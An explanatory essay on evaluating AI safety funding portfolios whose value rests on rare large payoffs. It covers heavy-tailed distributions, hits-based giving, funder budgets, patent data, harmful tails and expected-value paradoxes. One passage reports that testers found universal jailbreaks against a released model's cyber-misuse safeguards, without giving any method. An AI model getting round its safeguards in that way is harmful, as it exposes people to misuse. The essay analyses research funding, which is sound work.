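# How to evaluate AI safety research portfolios whose value lies in rare large payoffs

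## What these portfolios are and who has to judge them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because their developers lose control of them. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund much of it through grants. Many of these funders expect most of their projects to achieve little and a few to do most of the good, which makes the results hard to judge.

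Suppose a funder has backed fifty safety projects. After three years the projects have produced some papers and software, but none has changed how anyone builds or releases an AI system. The board must decide whether the funder chose badly or whether three years was too short. The record is consistent with both explanations. If only one project in a hundred ever succeeds on a large scale, even a funder with excellent judgement will most likely see fifty failures, just as a funder with no judgement would.

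The case is invented, but its scale is ordinary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. It made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that over £27 million is available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Somebody will presumably ask in 2029 what those 60 grants achieved.

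A portfolio is the set of projects or policies that one funder or developer pays for and judges together. A project's payoff is the good it does, measured in whatever unit the funder cares about, such as deaths averted or a lower chance of catastrophe, and it can be negative. A hit is a project whose payoff is so large that it accounts for much of the portfolio's total value, and the hit rate is the probability that a single project is a hit. The evaluation window is the period whose results an evaluator looks at, which for the board is three years. The horizon is the date after which a payoff no longer counts or can no longer help. For example, a method for controlling very capable AI systems has missed its horizon if it arrives after the disaster it was meant to prevent.

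### How a few projects can carry the average

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate sums and averages. Wealth, unlike height, is distributed this way, so one very rich person can own more than everyone else in a crowded room combined.

The standard model is the Pareto distribution, which has a smallest possible payoff, m, and a tail exponent, α (alpha). The chance that a project's payoff exceeds x is (m/x)^α. With a lower α, this chance falls more slowly as x grows, so the largest payoffs matter more.

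If m is 1 unit of good and α is 1.1, the median project delivers m × 2^(1/α), or about 1.9 units, and the mean is α × m/(α − 1), or 11 units. About 93% of projects fall below the mean, and the top 1% account for about two thirds of the expected total. If each grant costs as much as 5 units are worth, the typical grant is a clear loss, but the portfolio's expected return is more than twice its cost. With α at 3, the median is 1.26, the mean is 1.5, and the top 1% contribute less than 5% of the expected total. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and sample averages tend to keep rising as the sample grows.

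So a board that judges by the typical project can badly misjudge a portfolio of the first sort. Whether safety research has a tail this heavy is an empirical question. The model also overstates the value of ordinary projects, because it gives each at least 1 unit when many real grants yield nothing. If more than half yield nothing, the median is zero whatever the mean is.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, has made this pattern part of its stated method. In 2016 the grantmaker, which is financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, said it was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the overall expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of all possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy called this approach hits-based giving, and it gave up several habits that are sound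 elsewhere: insisting on strong evidence before funding something, seeking a high probability of success, deferring to expert opinion, and expecting to justify itself fully in writing. It warned that its best grants would often look like poor decisions to outsiders, and it admitted a real risk that the outsiders would be right.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, currently states the doctrine in *Hits-Based Giving*, which keeps the original example of two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected number of deaths prevented is 500 for both, and the funder regards them as equally promising.

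The two grants are equally valuable only if the 10% estimate is right. If the true chance is 5%, the risky grant is worth 250 deaths averted, half as much as the safe one, and no one can tell from a single failed grant whether the chance was 5% or 10%. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and adds that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. Uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to choose the lower-risk option even when the riskier one looks better in theory. The funder also declines projects when it cannot say what success would look like, and its staff forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts.

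The funder first cites historical examples as evidence that the approach works. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield farming now credited with saving roughly a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded the contraceptive research behind the birth control pill when the medical establishment largely shunned it. The nonprofit March of Dimes backed Jonas Salk's work despite scientific scepticism, and that work produced the first effective polio vaccine. The funder argues that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done a great deal of good per dollar.

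These cases show that enormous hits exist, but they are weak evidence of the hit rate, because the funder picked them afterwards for having succeeded and nobody has compared them with similar bets that came to nothing. Rockefeller also can't be credited with the whole billion. A grant should be judged by its counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and for the Green Revolution that is an unknown fraction of the total.

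The funder's own successes are more useful to the board with fifty projects because they come with dates, though none of the three described here is a grant for AI safety research. Coefficient first made a large grant to David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and the tools the laboratory built helped earn Baker the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its farm-animal programme began in 2016 and within a few years had helped win cage-free pledges from over 2,700 companies. It was also the first major funder of the movement to loosen American zoning rules. A three-year evaluation might have captured the results of the animal campaigns but would have ended well before the Nobel.

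Coefficient Giving also lists failures. Its funding for gene drives against malaria (genetic changes engineered to spread through wild mosquitoes) has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it supported advocates of stronger pandemic preparedness, but most of the public money they sought was never authorised. Many of its science projects finish without materially advancing their field, and others stall. The funder accepts these failures as part of pursuing large payoffs. That is consistent, but because the funder expects many failures, failures alone can't show that its approach is wrong. A bad run can count against the approach only if the funder has stated what hit rate it expects and how long success should take.

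A grant can also do outright harm. The funder says it considers the worst plausible case of each grant as well as the best. Whether a grant did harm can be disputed, as with the funder's past grant to OpenAI. A commenter under *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, thought the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". That is one reader's opinion, but a funder that counts only hits and grants that achieved nothing has no way to record harm.

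### Who pays, and how much

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform, lists what each of thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. It was last updated on 1 November. The last column below summarizes the bulletin's notes on where the 2026 figures come from.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Staff expectation |
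| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grantees yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper end of a plan covering all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Plan; over $60M mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Expected payout of its main round; smaller rounds pending |
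| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expectation for a first round with no published results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Extrapolation from giving to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | Yearly share of a €50M commitment |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from giving to 1 November |
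| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when its predecessor closed |

The 2025 column adds up to about $570 million and the 2026 column to about $1.85 billion. The 2026 total is mostly intentions. Some money appears twice. For instance, most of the Transformative AI Fund's $4 million was due to pass through the first Lightcone Commons round. Manifund thinks these repeats do not change the broad picture. The list leaves out some sizeable commitments, including computing time that NVIDIA values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

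More than half of the 2026 total is Coefficient's $1 billion, so that figure deserves a closer look. It goes back to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, where in May it was an expectation of AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. A firmer statement came in September, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By that account the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. An outsider would have struggled to confirm this. In mid-October the public grant lists that Manifund consulted showed about $287 million for 2026, and they omitted a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is the largest AI safety grant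 that Coefficient has made. (Coefficient also directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), but that total covers every cause it supports, global health and farm animals included.)

The thirteen rows overlap in both their sources of money and their grantees, so they do not represent thirteen independent judgements. Moskovitz finances Coefficient, is paying $29 million of SFF's main round, and has put money into Lightcone Commons. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research institute's principal backers in 2025, along with a pooled fund that the large AI developers helped to set up. If FAR.AI produces a hit, each of these funders can count it as its own success, and a total of their claimed successes will then include the same hit several times.

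Much larger sums may follow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described this projection as conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The value of this money also depends on the industry that the research is meant to make safe. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suspects that existing donors are heavily exposed to AI too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety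 grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field's funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A funder exposed to such a fall might have to stop making grants before its few big successes arrived, even if its board were willing to wait.

### Who does the judging

The board in the opening example is a simplification. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, and the organization cites a $10 million grant that it approved 12 days after the first conversation. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. SFF relied on twelve part-time recommenders for its 2026 main round, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time staff member.

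People disagree about how much this scarcity of judges matters. A commenter under the recruitment post argued that SFF's temporary evaluators study the field for a month or two and then move millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. If that works, the commenter said, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. The reply was that SFF almost entirely answers applications, whereas Coefficient increasingly looks for gaps, designs projects to fill them and recruits founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Both sides assume that someone can tell better projects from worse ones in advance, but they disagree about how much time that takes.

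### Gains to be won and losses to be prevented

These portfolios contain both research and deployment policies, which are a developer's or regulator's rules on when and how an AI system is released, restricted, paused or withdrawn. Funders pay for work on these rules as well as for research. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list among the efforts they value the "if-then" safety policies of AI companies, under which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models reach particular dangerous capabilities. The people who must judge such a rule in operation usually work for the developer or the regulator.

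When research produces a rare large gain, there is a result to point to, such as a technique that developers adopt, but when a deployment policy prevents a rare large loss, there is no event to observe. OpenAI's 2026 release of GPT-5.6 is a small example. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" so that its capabilities could be assessed, then opened it to the public on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. In testing before the public release, the UK's AI Security Institute took only hours to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the launch. OpenAI can estimate the sales and use it lost during the weeks of restriction, but the benefit is the number and size of the attacks that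 people would otherwise have carried out, which may be zero.

Even the direction of a policy's effect can be uncertain. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2020 their colleague Luke Muehlhauser could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards. A failed research project usually loses little more than its grant, but a deployment policy that fails in this way makes a disaster more likely. Until a disaster occurs, the policy's record looks the same as that of one that works.

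## Is the value of safety research really concentrated in a few successes?

A funder who accepts many failures for the sake of a few successes assumes that those successes produce most of the value. For AI safety research, this assumption has indirect support, from a general argument about how research comes to matter and from data in other fields where results could be quantified.

### Why multiplying factors produces unequal results

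The argument has three premises. First, a safety project does good only if the problem matters, the idea is sound, the researchers have the skill to carry it out, and AI developers adopt the result. Second, these factors multiply instead of adding up, because an excellent method that no developer uses makes no AI system safer. Third, the factors vary from project to project, more or less independently. If all three premises hold, the few projects that do well on every factor will do far more good than the rest.

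Suppose that each of the four factors is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Of every sixteen projects, we would then expect the following:

| Factors at the higher value | Projects | Value of each | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 81 | 32% |
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 42% |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 21% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | under 1% |

Each factor varies at most threefold, but because the factors multiply, the best project is worth 81 times as much as the worst, and the top five of the sixteen account for almost three quarters of the total value. If the factors were added instead, values would range only from 4 to 12, and the best project would account for 9% of the total.

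The physicist William Shockley used the same reasoning to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run or talk. Stanford's *How to publish* lists eight abilities from Shockley's model, including thinking of a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. The model multiplies these abilities, so a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would produce 1.5^8, or about 25 times, as much.

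The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities generally tends towards a bell curve. A product of many independent factors therefore tends towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, but its mean is always finite, unlike that of a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1 or less.

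The argument shows that results will be unequal, but not that they will be unequal enough for a few hits to dominate. In the example, the top 10% of projects hold about 38% of the value, even with every factor set to either 1 or 3. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 3, the top 10% hold less than a quarter.

In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) simulated projects using average success rates from earlier research at 16 companies. Projects there had a 57% chance of technical success, a 65% chance of reaching the market if they succeeded technically, and a 74% chance of adequate profit if they reached the market. The researchers varied each project's chances around these averages, multiplied the three chances together, and gave every project the same potential profit. The top 10% of projects collected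 23.8% of the total, far less than in any real data they had.

They came closer only when the potential profit itself varied widely. In a more detailed model of competing innovators, they drew potential profits from the very uneven distribution found across American manufacturing industries, and the top 10% then took between 45% and 55%. When larger potential profits also attracted more competitors, that share fell back to between 29% and 40%. If safety research works similarly, its value will be highly concentrated only if some safety problems matter far more than others, and it will be less concentrated if those problems also attract more researchers.

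The example's other premises are also open to doubt. Good ideas may be hardest to find for the most important problems. If projects scored high on importance exactly when they scored low on idea quality, those two factors would always multiply to 3, and the best project would be worth only nine times as much as the worst. Complete failures, by contrast, make value more concentrated. If developers ignore half of all projects entirely, the top 10% account for about 55% of the value instead of 38%. Complete failure is common in research, so the example probably understates concentration in this respect.

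### What other fields have measured

Scherer and colleagues compiled several data sets on the rewards from innovation. The table leaves out their data on start-up companies, where the top 10% accounted for about 60% of the total value. The last column gives the tail exponent they estimated from the most valuable part of each sample. They used roughly the top quarter in most cases, but about the top tenth of the German patents and about the top half of the patent groups from the six universities.

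| Innovations | What counts as value | Share of top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 772 German patents | Holders' own estimates | 88% | 0.87 |
| 222 patents on American inventions | Holders' own estimates | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| 118 groups of patents licensed by Harvard | Royalties, 1977–1995 | 84% | 0.71 |
| 350–466 groups of patents from six US universities | Royalties in a single year, 1991–1994 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
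| 98 drugs introduced in the 1970s | Estimated profits | 55% | 1.22 |
| 66 drugs introduced in 1980–1984 | Estimated profits | 48% | 1.36 |

The drugs may be less unequal because several patents often protect one drug, so each drug in the data already combines several inventions. Similarly, a grant that supports a whole research organization for three years pays for many ideas at once, so we should expect less inequality among such grants than among individual papers.

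Even for patents, the figures depend on the method. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports older estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes, in which the top 10% of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half held between 2% and 7%. Pakes estimated value from renewals, which show whether owners thought a patent was worth another year's fee. This method can't distinguish well between a valuable patent and an extraordinarily valuable one, since owners renew both. Scherer and colleagues asked owners what their patents were worth, which captures the extraordinary cases but relies on the owners' guesses.

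The tail exponents below 1 would imply an infinite mean if the data followed a Pareto distribution. But Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found that a lognormal distribution fitted the patent values best. Gwern, in *Leaky Pipelines*, notes that people who fit power laws, such as the Pareto, do not always compare them carefully with lognormals. For a funder, the choice of distribution matters mostly for payoffs larger than any yet seen, which are far more likely under a Pareto distribution with a low exponent. A sample of a few hundred projects contains too few extreme cases to estimate reliably how likely such payoffs are.

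A lognormal distribution can still be very uneven. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded that nobody should condemn a technology programme merely for having many economic failures, and that variation in returns does not average out even across a large number of projects. A funder with hundreds of grants can therefore do very well or very badly by luck.

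Data on scientists show the same broad pattern. Zener (1968) presented a typical laboratory distribution in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote much of the laboratory's output. Citations are also highly unequal across papers. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (Brown, 2026) reports that 2% of 911 Boston University faculty members in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine accounted for 20% of research spending in 2024. Mean spending per faculty member was $518,000, and the median was $212,000.

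None of these figures measures the good that research does. Royalties and profits reflect what an inventor can charge for and leave out benefits to everyone else. A publication count weights trivial and important papers equally, and a citation shows that another researcher noticed a paper, perhaps to criticize it. Brown's figures are costs, and they credit each grant entirely to the scientist who leads it. They also partly reflect funders' earlier beliefs about which scientists were good, so they aren't independent evidence that a few scientists produce most of the value.

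*Patenting with the stars* (2023) separately measures an innovation's private value, by its effect on the firm's share price, and its social value, by its intellectual impact. It also notes that patents miss open-source software, which matters here because safety researchers often give their tools and methods away. Social value could be even more concentrated than profit, since one free method can spread through a whole industry. It could also be less concentrated once we count only counterfactual value. If another team would have found the same method a year later, the grant deserves credit for only one year of use, however widely developers adopt it.

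### Unequal results can come from equal prospects

Results can be very unequal even when no one could have picked the winners in advance. Scherer and colleagues simulated 100 companies, each starting with an investment of $1,000. All had the same average growth rate, about 1% a month, and the same large random variation around it, so none was a better investment than any other at the start. After two years, the ten most valuable companies held 31% of the total value. After ten years they held 67%, slightly more than the share held by the top tenth of a sample of real technology companies.

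An early lead didn't guarantee a high final rank either. The company that was second after four years finished 28th, and the winner had been third. Someone who saw only the final ranking might well have attributed the winner's success to its management.

Luck can also become a lasting advantage in research, because an early success attracts money and collaborators, which make the next success more likely. The successful researcher then does have better prospects, but a funder choosing among beginners could not have predicted who that would be.

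Value can be concentrated after the fact, when a few projects produce most of the results, or in advance, when a few of the available projects have most of the expected value. A funder gains from choosing carefully only if value is concentrated in advance.

In a simple example, 100 possible projects each either achieve nothing or are a hit worth 1,000 units. If every project has a 1% chance of being a hit, each has an expected value of 10. If instead ten projects have an 8% chance and the other ninety have about 0.22%, the average chance is still 1%, but the ten have an expected value of 80 each and the rest about 2 each.

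A funder who pays for all 100 projects can hardly tell the two versions apart. The chance of no hits is 37% with equal prospects and 36% with unequal ones, and the chance of exactly one hit is 37% and 38%, respectively. Either way, one project will often account for all the good done.

Now suppose the funder can afford only ten projects. If all projects have equal prospects, it doesn't matter which ten the funder picks, because any ten have a combined expected value of 100 and a 10% chance of including a hit. If prospects are unequal, a funder who can identify the ten good projects gets an expected value of 800 and a 57% chance of a hit, while one who can't and picks at random still gets an expected value of 100. In this example, skill in choosing can therefore produce up to eight times as much expected value for the same money. But the funder can't tell from the hits alone whether the projects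 had unequal prospects. Testing that would require comparing the hits with the ratings that projects received before they began.

The multiplicative argument applies in advance only to the extent that a funder can observe the factors early. At the start, a funder can at least partly assess a problem's importance and a researcher's record, but it is much harder to know whether developers will adopt a method several years later. A funder might therefore see a fourfold difference in expected value between two projects whose results later differ by a factor of a hundred. Selection would still be worthwhile, but much less so than the final results suggest.

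### What is known about AI safety projects

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) is the closest thing to a direct estimate for AI safety. Six researchers estimated, in hindsight, the counterfactual value of nine grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made four years earlier. They compared the grants in pairs, then used a different method to estimate each one relative to a common reference, and then gave a best guess. Most also discussed the grants for an hour before revising their numbers.

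Many participants attributed most of the value to one grant. One participant assigned 71% of the total value to a $429,770 grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford University, more than three times the share of the next most valuable grant. Two of the other grants were for over $1.1 million each. Participants widely regarded several grants as close to worthless. Sempere described the pattern as similar to a power law, though somewhat flatter.

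These are judgements, and the experiment gives reasons not to rely on them heavily. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and his briefing included some of his own opinions. A participant's two initial estimates for the same grant often did not overlap, although each was a range meant to contain the answer with 90% probability. The participants mostly agreed after the discussion, but they may have deferred to one another, and Sempere considered their agreement only weak evidence of accuracy. He also thought the ranges were generally too narrow.

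Sempere then tried to estimate the value of the Oxford group directly, by multiplying probabilities. He assumed a 12% chance that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that the British company DeepMind would then build it. If DeepMind did, he assumed, the group's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reported that the group reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) by about 0.08 percentage points, but the numbers he lists multiply to 0.16. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, his estimate was 0.52 percentage points.

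An estimate that changes this much can't show how concentrated the value of nine grants is. Using such a calculation to support the multiplicative argument would also be circular, because the calculation assumes that the factors multiply. Even if the participants were right about the Oxford grant in 2022, they were judging it in hindsight, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could have ranked it first in 2018.

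Comparisons between kinds of work are even less settled. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* objected that the survey defined a "5%" improvement in policy so poorly that almost any clarification would change the answers drastically.

AI safety appears to have no equivalent of the patent surveys, in which someone recorded the value of hundreds of projects decades later. Given the general argument and the evidence from other fields, the best tenth of safety projects will probably turn out to have done half of the good or more. But this estimate relies on an analogy with patents and drugs, where the value was money. A funder choosing between today's proposals needs to know how far their expected values differ, which is much less certain.

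### When the rare large effect is harmful

The discussion so far has assumed that every payoff is zero or positive. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few altruistic projects to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm. They argue, for example, that a project with an ambitious goal may crowd out a more competent group by discouraging it from pursuing the same goal. If that group would have succeeded and the project fails, the loss is as large as the success would have been.

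The same multiplication can produce large harms. Importance, skill and uptake determine the size of a project's effect, but not whether it is good or bad. If the underlying idea is mistaken in a way that makes AI systems more dangerous, skilled researchers and enthusiastic developers make the damage worse. The project worth 81 units in the earlier example would then be worth −81. A class of projects could therefore do harm overall even if almost every project in it did some good, and Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that anyone judging a class has to consider its worst members as well as its best.

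The main worry about safety research in particular is that it could speed up the release of unsafe systems. Companies are reluctant to sell an AI system that fails in obvious ways, so research that removes the obvious failures makes release more attractive. Companies would also suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they may accept more risk than is good for everyone else.

Imagine a developer that will release a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Without a certain piece of safety research the chance is 15%, and with it 8%. If the developer would otherwise have kept the system back, the research has raised the risk from zero to 8%. If the developer would have released it anyway, the research has cut the risk almost in half. On these numbers, the research does harm whenever the chance of release without it is below about 53%. (This ignores the benefits of the system,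 and the possibility that holding it back only delays the danger.)

In the worst case, the research removes visible failures but leaves a hidden one. The developer believes the risk has fallen to 8% when it is still 15%. The research then can't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if it makes release more likely. This could happen if systems that seem safe at one level of ability abruptly become dangerous at the next.

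If competition will push companies to release their systems regardless, safety research mostly reduces the harm. If failures get worse gradually instead of abruptly, each improvement makes them less severe, and developers get warnings along the way. Companies also have their own reasons to fix problems that embarrass them or drive customers away, so outside funding for such work may change little. Theoretical work with no immediate product is less likely to happen without a grant, so its benefits are more clearly due to the grant, but so is any harm it causes if it ends up making a dangerous system profitable.

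Funders can also favour research that adds little to what AI systems can do, though the line is often hard to draw. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected to Open Philanthropy grants for tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. At least two went to professors developing such agents, including one of $1,045,620 to Princeton University. A good test lets outsiders see what agents can do before they become dangerous, but it also gives developers a target to improve against. The grants could therefore do harm, though defun did not show that they had.

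A larger dispute concerns the AI companies. Some people in the field believe that early concern about AI safety led to the creation of several leading developers, and they consider this the greatest harm it did. Others reply that the same engineers would have joined companies that cared less about safety. The disagreement is about what would have happened without that early concern, which may be why years of evidence have not settled it.

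The portfolio's value depends heavily on whether the largest effects are good or bad. In the Pareto example with a tail exponent of 1.1, the average project delivered 11 units of good and cost 5. If half of all projects, large and small alike, did harm of the same size instead, the average effect would be zero and the full cost would be lost. The portfolio would break even with about 27% of projects harmful. With an exponent of 1 or less for both benefits and harms, the expected value would be undefined, because calculating it would mean subtracting one infinite quantity from another.

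Even rare harm can ruin the portfolio if it occurs among the largest projects. In that example, the top 1% of projects held about two thirds of the expected value. If half of them, or one project in 200 overall, turned out to be harmful while every other project did good, the average would fall from 11 units to about 3.8, which is less than the cost.

The positive and negative tails need not be equally heavy, and Kokotajlo and Oprea's argument does not show that they are. People usually choose safety projects because they expect them to help, which is some reason to think the positive tail is heavier. But how much heavier is again a matter of judgement. Sempere's participants had four years of hindsight and only nine grants to consider, and they still disagreed about how negative a grant's value could be.

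## Which quantity to judge by when the payoff is improbable

A funder has to choose which quantity to judge a portfolio by before it can measure how well the portfolio is doing, and better measurement won't settle that choice. Suppose one portfolio has fifty projects, each with a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units of good, and another has fifty projects, each with a 10% chance of producing 40 units. The first has an expected value of 500 units and the second 200, but the first has about a 60% chance of producing nothing, while the second has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. A funder should choose the first portfolio if it judges by expected value, and the second if it judges by the most likely result or the chance of at least one success.

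### The long-run argument for expected value

The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that it works out best in the long run. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent bets is almost certainly close to their expected value. With 50 projects in each portfolio, the first beats the second's average total only if it has a hit, which happens about 40% of the time. With 500 projects in each, the first beats the second's average total about 88% of the time, and with 5,000 it is nearly certain to.

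A heavy tail increases the number of projects needed. If payoffs have a finite variance, quadrupling the number of projects halves the typical gap between the average result and the expected value. For a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1, halving the gap takes about 2,000 times as many projects. The projects also have to be independent. If all 5,000 rely on one assumption about how developers will build advanced AI, and that assumption has a 1% chance of being true, there is a 99% chance that they all fail, even though their expected value can stay the same.

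Some people also make too few bets for the argument to apply to them. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* discusses a version of this objection by the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that a human life is too short for very improbable gambles to average out, so people who care how their own lives go have little reason to adopt a policy that benefits them only in the very long run. Wilkinson replies that morality is different because how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and across all of them even very improbable gambles eventually succeed. He doesn't consider this reply decisive. It is weakest for the largest risks, because a thousand funders who each bet on preventing the same catastrophe all share one outcome, so their bets can't average out.

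The economist Paul Samuelson raised a different objection in 1963. He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets, which together have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that the colleague's choices were inconsistent if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to. After 99 tosses, he would refuse the last one. That leaves a series of 99 tosses, but he would refuse the last of those too, and so on back to the first.

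Samuelson argued that adding bets does not reduce risk. Over 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the winnings rises from $150 to $1,500, and the worst possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000. Dividing the original bet into 100 tosses for $2 against $1 does reduce risk, because it keeps the expected gain at $50 and cuts the standard deviation to $15. So compared with a funder who spends $50 million on one project, one who splits it among fifty independent projects takes less risk, and one who makes fifty grants of $50 million takes more.

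Samuelson's condition is strong. Someone who would refuse the bet today, but accept it with a few thousand dollars more in the bank, can consistently accept the series. It's also unclear why a person's attitude to one bet should determine their attitude to the series and not the other way round. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, reasons from the series to the single choice in moral cases. When people consider a long series of decisions as a whole, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximize expected value every time. To the extent that the series should guide each choice, they should therefore maximize expected value in the current one. This argument is stronger for a foundation that makes hundreds of grants on unrelated problems than for a donor who makes one large gift.

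### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Expected value also has a problem that no number of bets removes. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected value is infinite. But the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports the philosopher Ian Hacking's suggestion that $25 is a reasonable maximum price. (An older version of the entry puts the chance of winning more than that at less than 1 in 25, but with these prizes it is 1 in 16.)

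No real bank could pay the larger prizes. If the bank can pay at most about $1.1 trillion, the expected value falls from infinity to $41. AI safety has a similar limit in one respect, since no project can remove more than the whole risk of catastrophe. But the value of preventing extinction may depend on how many people would live if it were prevented. On some views that number is so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction outweighs any benefit a funder could be sure of.

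Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging shows how someone could exploit this. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but however low a probability he gives it, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. If the probability falls faster than the promised reward grows, the stranger gains nothing by raising the offer. The same test applies to a grant proposal whose claimed benefit grows from a million lives to a trillion without new evidence.

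Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of evaluating improbable large payoffs has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each one looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, however, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

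Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who would refuse some exchange in this series timid. At the exchange they refuse, no increase in the payoff makes up for a slightly lower probability. The most natural reason to refuse is that value has an upper limit. But then the importance of a new benefit can depend on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on what has happened in distant galaxies that we can't affect.

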